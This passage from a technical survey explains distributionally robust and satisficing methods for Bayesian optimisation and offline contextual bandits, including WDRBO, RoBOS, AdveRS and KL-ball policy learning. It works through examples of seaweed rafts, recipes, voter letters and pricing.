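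Suppose the context is wind speed, from 0 in a calm week to 20 metres per second in a storm, and yields fall linearly as wind speed rises. Moving 30% of the weeks from calm to storm shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of 6 metres per second. Raft A loses 0.4 tonnes for each extra metre per second of wind and B loses 0.05, so the largest possible losses in average yield within that distance are again 2.4 and 0.3 tonnes. In general, if L is the steepest rate at which a design's yield can change with the context (its Lipschitz constant), moving to any distribution within distance ρ changes the average yield by at most ρL.

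Micheli, Balta and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with Continuous Context*. Their algorithm, WDRBO, chooses the design that maximises the reference average of its upper confidence bounds minus ρ times their Lipschitz constant. It needs no inner search and no list of separate contexts. The penalty can be far too large when a yield changes abruptly, because it applies the steepest slope everywhere. If A's whole loss of 8 tonnes occurred between 14 and 16 metres per second, L would be 4, and a radius of 6 would give a penalty of 24 tonnes.

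Unlike Kirschner and colleagues, Micheli and colleagues compare the learner with the best design for the true distribution of contexts. Their regret bound is of order γ_T√T plus √γ_T times the sum of the radii, so a fixed radius again allows regret proportional to T. When the reference distribution is built from past contexts and the true distribution doesn't change, they obtain regret of order √T for the squared exponential kernel, up to logarithmic factors.

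This result requires a careful choice of radius. With six context variables, halving the Wasserstein distance between the record and the true distribution takes about 64 times as many observations, so a radius that had to cover this distance would shrink very slowly. Micheli and colleagues instead choose a radius that covers only the error in the averages the learner uses. For smooth kernels, this error falls roughly as 1/√t.

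One of their tests kept the wrong reference throughout. The contexts averaged 0.6 with a spread of 0.2, while the reference had an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1. The reward was

f(x, c) = 1 − |c − 0.5|/(|x| + 0.2) − √(|x| + 0.05)

With a radius of 0.1, WDRBO had lower regret over 100 rounds than ERBO, the same algorithm with a radius of zero. The radius suited the problem unusually well. If the spreads are standard deviations, the average of |c − 0.5| is 0.08 under the reference distribution and 0.18 under the true one, and the penalty, 0.1/(|x| + 0.2), has the same effect as adding the missing 0.1.

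### When past contexts are a good guide

The robust methods had a much smaller advantage when the contexts came from a fixed distribution that the learner could estimate from experience. Micheli and colleagues found that ERBO did very well in these tests, as did SBO-KDE, a method by Huang and colleagues (2024) that smooths the observed contexts into a continuous distribution and maximises the average.

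*Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (Ramazyan and Derkach, 2026) compared these methods with a new one, EDRBO, over 200 rounds and ten random seeds. EDRBO fits four GPs with different kernels and averages their means and standard deviations. It scores a design by the average upper confidence bound plus a disagreement bonus proportional to the largest difference between any one model and the average.

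| Method | Protection against a shift in contexts | Average rank (Ramazyan and Derkach) | Seconds for 100 rounds on the Ackley function (Micheli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDRBO | Bonus for disagreement between models | 2.0 | not tested |
| ERBO | None | 2.6 | 44 |
| SBO-KDE | None | 2.9 | 47 |
| WDRBO | Wasserstein set | 4.0 | 44 |
| GP-UCB | None, ignores the context | 4.8 | 16 |
| DRBO-KDE | Total-variation set around the smoothed distribution | 5.0 | 600 |
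| DRBO | Kernel-distance set | 6.8 | not reported |
| StableOpt | Worst plausible context | 8.9 | not reported |

EDRBO had the best average rank, and on the Ackley function its regret was 274, compared with 454 for ERBO and 652 for WDRBO. But across the experiments, EDRBO did not differ significantly from ERBO, SBO-KDE or WDRBO, even at the 10% level. The two methods ranked just behind EDRBO have no protection against a shift. All these rankings use regret under the true distribution, which penalises caution that turns out to be unnecessary.

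Although Ramazyan and Derkach start from a Wasserstein set, their final rule adds a bonus instead of subtracting a penalty. The bonus encourages the learner to explore where the models disagree, but it doesn't favour designs that tolerate a change in the weather. It vanishes once all four models agree on the yields of the two rafts. With a reference of q = 0.2, the rule then chooses raft A even if storms now come half the time. Their regret bound doesn't include the distance between the reference and the true distribution, so it can hold only if the reference approaches the truth, as happens when the reference is a growing record of contexts from a fixed distribution.

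### The wrong radius

A robust method is most useful when future conditions may differ from past ones, but then past data can't determine the radius ρ. If the company sets ρ at 0.3 and the storm probability stays at 0.2, it uses raft B and loses 1.6 tonnes a week compared with raft A. If it sets ρ at 0.1 and the probability rises to 0.5, it uses raft A and loses 0.5 tonnes a week compared with raft B, just as it would have without precautions. At a storm probability of 0.9, that loss would be 3.3 tonnes a week.

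In *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023) tested distributionally robust Bayesian optimisation (DRBO) with the radius set to the actual distance between the reference and true distributions, to a third of it and to three times it. Only one design on their test function reached the target, and DRBO found it when the radius was correct. With the small radius it settled on a design that missed the target, and with the large radius it settled on a different one that also missed, so in both cases its total shortfall grew every round.

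### Fixing a target instead

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means looking for a result that is good enough instead of the best one. The user sets a target τ for the average reward, and a robust satisficing method looks for the design that misses this target by the least as conditions move away from the reference. Saday and colleagues define the fragility of a design x as the smallest k ≥ 0 for which

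E_Q[f(x, c)] ≥ τ − k · (distance from Q to the reference)

holds for every distribution Q. There is no ambiguity set, so no shift lies outside the guarantee, although the guarantee weakens as the shift grows. A design that misses the target under the reference itself has infinite fragility.

Suppose the seaweed company sets a target of 6.5 tonnes, again with a reference of q = 0.2 and the change in q as the distance. Both rafts reach the target under the reference. If every week is stormy, q shifts by 0.8. Raft A then yields 2 tonnes, 4.5 below the target, so its fragility is 4.5/0.8 = 5.625. Raft B yields 6 tonnes, 0.5 below the target, so its fragility is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. No smaller shift gives a higher ratio for either raft. The company chooses B, which will average at least 6.5 tonnes minus 0.625 times the change in q.

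If the target is 7 tonnes, B falls short even at q = 0.2 and the company has to choose A. The target therefore affects the decision as much as a radius does:

| Raft | Radius at which it wins | Target at which it wins | Yield at q = 0.2 | Yield at q = 0.5 | Yield at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below 0.23 | Above 6.8, up to 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| B | Above 0.23 | From 2 to 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.1 |

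The case for a target is that people often know what they need better than they know how wrong their forecasts are. A company with a contract for 6.5 tonnes a week can set τ without knowing anything about future storms. A company that wants to earn as much as possible has no such figure, so to choose one it must decide how much yield to give up for safety.

RoBOS, the algorithm of Saday and colleagues, replaces the unknown yields with their upper confidence bounds, uses these to calculate each design's fragility, and chooses the design with the lowest fragility. They measure its performance by lenient regret and robust satisficing regret. Lenient regret adds up the shortfalls from the target under the true distribution, with no credit for exceeding the target. Robust satisficing regret replaces the target with the yield that the least fragile design guarantees, which falls as conditions shift.

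With a target of 6.5 tonnes and a storm probability of 0.7, raft B averages 6.3 tonnes, so it adds 0.2 a week to lenient regret. It adds nothing to robust satisficing regret, because its average is above the lowered benchmark of about 6.2. Raft A averages 4.4, which adds 2.1 a week to lenient regret and about 1.8 to robust satisficing regret.

RoBOS has robust satisficing regret of order γ_T√T whatever the size of the shift. Its lenient regret has an extra term proportional to the sum of the shifts. DRBO has a similar term, but RoBOS doesn't require the learner to know the shifts in advance. Both RoBOS bounds assume that some design reaches the target under the reference. If none does, every design has infinite fragility and robust satisficing regret is zero no matter what the learner chooses. Saday and colleagues suggest lowering the target during the run if the confidence bounds show that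 it may be out of reach.

Another test of RoBOS used a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The learner chose an insulin dose after a meal, using the patient's estimate of its carbohydrate content. The aim was to keep blood glucose within 10 mg/dl of 112.5 mg/dl, a range that a clinician could specify directly. Errors in the patient's estimate shifted the context distribution. DRBO could do better than RoBOS when it knew the exact size of the shift in each round, but RoBOS did better when DRBO's radius was three times too large or too small.

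### Targets for perturbed inputs

The same idea works when the input is perturbed. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2025), in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, give two algorithms for a learner that picks a point but observes the reward at a nearby point chosen by an adversary. AdveRS-1 minimises fragility, defined here using the distance between the two points instead of the distance between distributions. AdveRS-2 looks for the point with the largest critical radius, the distance within which every neighbour reaches the target.

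AdveRS-2 fixes a target yield and maximises the error that a recipe can tolerate while still meeting it, whereas StableOpt fixes the size of the error and maximises the guaranteed yield. In the example of the sugar scales, a target of 0.60 allows an error of 0.67 grams for recipe A and 1.33 grams for recipe B, so AdveRS-2 chooses B. It would choose A for any target above 0.625, the yield that both recipes guarantee at StableOpt's switching radius of 0.5 grams. With a target of 0.60 and errors of at most 2 grams, A's fragility is 0.10 per gram and B's is 0.01, so AdveRS-1 also chooses B.

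If the adversary's errors always stay within the best critical radius, AdveRS-2 has lenient regret of order γ_T√T. AdveRS-1 doesn't need this condition, but its bound has an extra term proportional to the sum of the errors. Saday and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid such a term on some problems. For example, if two actions yield rewards of 0 and 1, an adversary that can replace the second action with the first can keep the learner from ever seeing a reward of 1.

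An experiment compared AdveRS-1 and AdveRS-2 with StableOpt on a synthetic function, averaging over 100 runs. When the true error was 0.5 and the target was reachable, AdveRS-2 consistently reached it. StableOpt's lenient regret grew linearly if its radius was half the true error or four times it. AdveRS-1 sometimes missed the target but still did better than StableOpt with a wrong radius. When the true error was 1.5, no point could guarantee the target and every method's regret grew linearly. A compromise between the two AdveRS algorithms had the lowest regret. Its guarantee falls with the square of the error, so small errors reduce it very little.

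In a second diabetes simulation, the error in the carbohydrate estimate had a standard deviation of 32, roughly the carbohydrate in two slices of bread. Every method's lenient regret grew linearly. StableOpt did best when its radius equalled that standard deviation, but both satisficing algorithms did better than it when its radius was wrong.

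## Learning policies from logged data for a different population

Suppose the laboratory can't run any more trials but has last year's records, which list the composition of each molasses delivery, the recipe the technician used and whether the batch passed a quality test. All the molasses came from one region, and the laboratory now has to write instructions that a factory in another region will follow from its first day. This is an offline, or batch, contextual bandit problem. Each record shows only the result of the recipe the technician chose under an old policy, so the laboratory has to estimate how a new policy would have done.

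Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, distinguish two ways the new population can differ from the old one. In a covariate shift, the mix of contexts changes, for example because high-sulphur deliveries become more common. In concept drift, the same context leads to different rewards, perhaps because the new molasses contains a mineral that nobody measures.

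A covariate shift can matter even though the best recipe for a high-sulphur delivery doesn't depend on how many such deliveries arrive. The old records may include too few of them to show which recipe is best. The factory may also need simple instructions, such as a short decision tree. No short tree suits every delivery, so the best one depends on which deliveries are most common.

### The worst case over a Kullback–Leibler ball

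Inverse-propensity weighting (IPW) estimates how well a new policy would have performed in the old population. The laboratory keeps the records in which the technician used the recipe the new policy would have chosen. It then divides each reward by the probability of the choice that produced it, as EXP3 does. If the technician used recipe B for a fifth of similar deliveries, each record of B counts five times. The estimate is correct on average if every recipe had at least some minimum chance of being chosen in every context, and if the technician's choices depended only on chance and the recorded context. A technician who switched to B whenever a delivery smelt odd, without recording the smell, would break the second condition.

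To allow for a new population, Blanchet and colleagues consider every joint distribution of contexts and rewards whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old one is at most ρ. The formula for φ-divergences in Bayesian optimisation had two extra numbers, λ and b. For the KL divergence, b has an exact solution, so a policy's worst-case average reward is

max over λ ≥ 0 of −λ log E[exp(−Y/λ)] − λρ

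where Y is the reward under the policy and E is the average over the old population. The laboratory therefore has to search over only one number. In the worst population, the frequency of each outcome changes by a factor proportional to exp(−Y/λ), which makes low rewards more common.

Suppose a policy's batches pass half the time, a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, and ρ is 0.1. The best λ is about 1.06, for which exp(−1/λ) is 0.39. The average of 0.39 and 1 is 0.695, and −1.06 × log 0.695 is 0.386. Subtracting λρ, or 0.106, leaves a worst-case pass rate of 0.28. In the worst-case population, passes are 0.56 times as common as before and failures 1.44 times as common.

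| Radius ρ | Worst-case pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.69 or more | 0 |

A policy that always earns exactly 0.4 has a worst case of 0.4 at every radius ρ, because changing the frequencies of identical outcomes has no effect. It becomes the robust choice once ρ exceeds 0.02. For normally distributed rewards, the robust rule picks the action with the highest μ − σ²/(2λ), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of its reward. But a KL ball, like a χ² set, can't add outcomes that are missing from the logged data, so a policy with steady logged rewards may look safer than it is.

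Blanchet and colleagues estimate the worst case from logged data by replacing E[exp(−Y/λ)] with an IPW average whose weights they rescale to sum to 1. The rescaling is necessary because, without it, the formula grows without limit as λ increases whenever the weights average less than e^(−ρ), which is about 0.905 for a radius ρ of 0.1.

The learning procedure alternates between searching for the policy with the smallest weighted average of exp(−Y/λ) while λ is fixed, and updating λ while the policy is fixed. If each step succeeds, the estimated worst-case reward never falls, but the procedure may stop at a policy that is only locally best.

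Robust regret is the loss per decision compared with the best policy in the permitted class. Blanchet and colleagues prove that this regret falls as n^(−1/2) for n records, so halving it takes four times as many records. They also prove a matching lower bound for two actions and radii up to 0.226. The upper bound requires every possible reward to have some minimum probability or density in every context.

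### Letters to voters

Blanchet and colleagues tested the method on data from an experiment before Michigan's August 2006 primary election, in which researchers randomly assigned voters to receive either no letter or one of four letters, each applying more social pressure to vote than the last. The strongest letter showed the voting records of the recipient's household and neighbours, and said a follow-up would come after the election. The dataset covers 180,002 voters in 101 cities.

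The reward was 1 if the person voted and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty that rose from 0.30 for no letter to 0.38 for the strongest letter. Blanchet and colleagues set these penalties close to the average turnout under each option, so no option was much better than the others overall. They trained small decision trees on 100 cities, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for every city.

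| Radius in training | Standard deviation across cities | 5th percentile | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 0.099 | −0.110 | −0.036 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | −0.101 | −0.022 |
| 0.2 | 0.090 | −0.079 | −0.022 |
| 0.3 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.019 |
| 0.4 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.020 |

The robust trees did better in the worst cities, and their average reward was similar to the ordinary tree's. With a radius of 0.4, however, a typical tree assigned almost everyone to get no letter. As the radius grows, the worst case approaches the lowest possible reward, which is −0.30 for no letter and −0.38 for the strongest letter.

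Part of the narrower spread may come from the scoring. In a city of average size, about 990 voters received no letter and only about 200 received each type of letter, so the score of a tree that sends few letters is less noisy. Robustness may also reduce performance more on other datasets, because the costs in this one made the options nearly equal on average.

The regret theorem is of little use for a dataset of this size. For trees like these and options with a probability of at least 1/9, the version for pass-or-fail rewards requires about two billion records, even if both outcomes are equally likely.

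### When nobody recorded the old policy

In the voting experiment, the probability of sending each letter was known. A laboratory usually has to estimate the probability that its technicians chose each recipe, and the error in a flexible estimate may shrink only as n^(−1/4). With 10,000 records, that is about 0.1, compared with 0.01 for a rate of n^(−1/2). This larger error carries over into the IPW estimate of the policy's score.

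Doubly robust estimation adds a second model, which predicts the reward from the context and recipe. The score starts with the predicted reward of the recipe that the new policy would choose. If the technician used the same recipe, the laboratory adds the prediction error (observed reward minus predicted reward), divided by the estimated probability of that choice. The score is correct on average if either model is correct, because correct predictions make these additions average zero and correct probabilities make them cancel the prediction errors on average. When both models are slightly wrong, the remaining error is roughly the product of their errors, so errors of 0.1 in each leave about 0.01.

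A doubly robust score alone doesn't protect against a change of population. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Kallus, Mao and colleagues, 2022) combines double robustness with this protection. The combination is difficult because the worst-case formula requires a prediction of exp(−Y/λ) instead of Y, and the right λ isn't known in advance. A direct approach would therefore need a separate model for every possible λ.

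To evaluate a single policy, the method uses part of the data to estimate λ roughly, then fits models for exp(−Y/λ) and Y·exp(−Y/λ) at that value only. The second model is needed because the equation that determines the best λ contains both quantities. With both models, small errors in either have almost no effect on the estimate. In large samples, the estimate has the lowest variance that any regular estimator can achieve. IPW does not reach this minimum, even when the old policy is known.

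Learning is harder because the best λ differs between policies. The learning version therefore needs predictions over a continuous range of λ. Its robust regret falls as n^(−1/2) if the product of the two models' errors shrinks fast enough.

### Changing what may shift

A single radius has to cover both kinds of shift, so it can be far too large for one of them. Suppose 10% of the old deliveries were high in sulphur and 50% of the new ones are. This change has a KL divergence of 0.51. A ball large enough to include it also includes populations in which the mix of deliveries stays the same but a pass rate of 0.5 falls to about 0.04.

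Mu and colleagues (2022) use what they call a factored set, which has separate radii for contexts and rewards. With a radius of 0.51 for contexts and 0.01 for rewards, a recipe that passes half the time on each kind of molasses has a worst-case pass rate of 0.43. Wang and colleagues (2025) study concept drift and let only the rewards for a given context change. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) reports a method whose regret falls as n^(−1/2), with a matching lower bound.

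Shen and colleagues (2024) instead use a Wasserstein set, which can add new contexts and rewards. This is difficult with logged data, as Blanchet and colleagues had explained. If an adversary moves a delivery to a slightly different composition, the policy may choose a different recipe there, and the log has no result for that recipe on that delivery.

### Faster rates when near-ties are rare

Mandal studies the case of two actions in which only the mix of contexts changes. The objective is the average amount by which the policy's choice beats the other action in the worst population within the radius. A population in which both actions do badly therefore lowers the objective only if it also reduces the difference between them.

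The basic algorithm uses doubly robust estimates and has regret of order n^(−1/2), provided the product of the two models' errors shrinks at least that fast. A second version does better if near-ties are rare. In the usual form of this margin condition, which Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) introduced to policy learning, the share of contexts in which the two actions differ by less than t is at most of order t^α. Mandal applies a condition of this type to the worst-case population and obtains regret of order

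n^(−(1+α)/(2+α))

up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 records, and ignoring constants, this is 0.01 for α = 0, about 0.002 for α = 1 and 0.001 for α = 2. A larger α means that fewer contexts are close calls, so a modest number of records is enough to get most decisions right. This is compatible with the lower bound of Wang and colleagues, which comes from the hardest problems, and the margin condition excludes those.

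The faster rate also requires a correction to the robust objective. If the adversary picks the worst population using the same records that score the learner's policy, it can exploit their random errors, which biases the estimate by order n^(−1/2). Mandal splits the records to correct this bias. The robust method did better than ordinary policy learning on partly simulated data based on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, with training and test data from different counties. It remained competitive when there was no shift.

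*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the margin condition by letting the policy defer a decision. Deferring earns the average of the two actions' rewards plus a small bonus p, so it earns more than either action when their rewards differ by less than 2p. The algorithm finds a set of nearly optimal policies and defers only where they disagree. Its regret, measured with the bonus, falls roughly as 1/(pn) when the old policy is known. Sawarni and colleagues also describe deferral as a hedge against small shifts in the data.

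### Setting prices from past sales

A shop that wants to set prices from past sales may also have no record of a sale at exactly the price a new policy would choose. The usual solution is to use records with prices within a distance h of that price. This introduces an error of order h^s, where s measures how smoothly demand changes with price. It also leaves only about Th of the T records, so the random error is of order 1/√(Th). Choosing h to balance the two errors gives a total error of order T^(−s/(2s+1)).

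Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing*, prove a robust regret bound at this rate for s = 1 and s = 2, up to logarithmic factors. A customer's spending drops to zero when the price exceeds what they will pay, but that limit varies between customers, so average revenue can still change smoothly with price. For a million records, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 0.010 for s = 1 and 0.004 for s = 2, compared with 0.032 for an earlier IPW method by Leung and colleagues (2025). With a fixed list of prices, a rate of T^(−1/2) would give 0.001.

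The theory assumes that every policy has positive worst-case revenue, which tightly limits the radius. If 5% of visitors buy at a given price, a KL ball of radius 0.052 already includes a population in which nobody buys. At a radius of 0.2, any price that fewer than about 18% of visitors accept would have zero worst-case revenue, and the method couldn't rank such prices.

### Pessimism and the choice of radius

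In *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025) argue that distance-based sets contain many implausible populations, which makes estimates overly pessimistic. They propose a causal model in which the user specifies which variables affect which others. Fitting the model to different cities, for example, gives a range for each effect, and the algorithm searches these ranges for the worst combination.

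On both synthetic data and the Michigan voting data, Avery and colleagues' causal method gave estimates of worst-case rewards that were closer to the observed worst case than those from a KL ball or a factored set. The comparison favours narrower sets, because the "true" worst case was the lowest result among 1,000 simulated datasets or a handful of cities, and a KL ball also protects against populations outside such a sample. The causal method requires a reasonably accurate causal graph, and its estimates became more variable when Avery and colleagues introduced errors into the graph.

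The pessimism mattered less for choosing a policy. On the voting data, the causal method did no better than the KL methods, because a worst-case estimate can be far too low for every policy and still rank the policies correctly. But on the synthetic data, the factored method failed to converge. Avery and colleagues accept that a KL ball may be a good model when the new population differs only slightly from the old.

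Judging each policy against the best policy for each possible population would prevent a population where every policy does badly from dominating the decision. Blanchet and colleagues rejected this approach because its regret doesn't approach zero, however many records there are. Different populations can have different best policies, and the learner has to choose one policy without knowing which population it will face.

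Records from one population can't determine the radius, but records from several can give some indication. Blanchet and colleagues repeatedly split the Michigan cities at random into groups of 20% and 80% and estimated the KL divergence between them. About 90% of the estimates were below 0.2. These estimates are a reasonable guide to the radius for another city in Michigan, but a less reasonable one for another country or a later decade.

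They also suggest treating robustness as insurance. The user calculates the best worst-case reward at each radius and chooses the largest radius at which that reward is still acceptably close to the ordinary optimum. For the policy with a pass rate of 0.5, a user willing to accept a worst case of 0.4 could set the radius at 0.02. If the population doesn't change, choosing the robust policy loses at most the accepted amount, and usually less.

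In a simulation by Blanchet and colleagues, the exact radius made little difference. They trained policies with a radius of 0.2 and tested them at radii from 0.02 to 0.4. The robust policy's worst-case reward was slightly higher than the ordinary policy's at every radius tested, with 0.216 against 0.214 at the smallest and 0.065 against 0.060 at the largest. They also suggest that online learning could take over once the policy is in use, which would let the factory use its own results to correct a poorly chosen radius.
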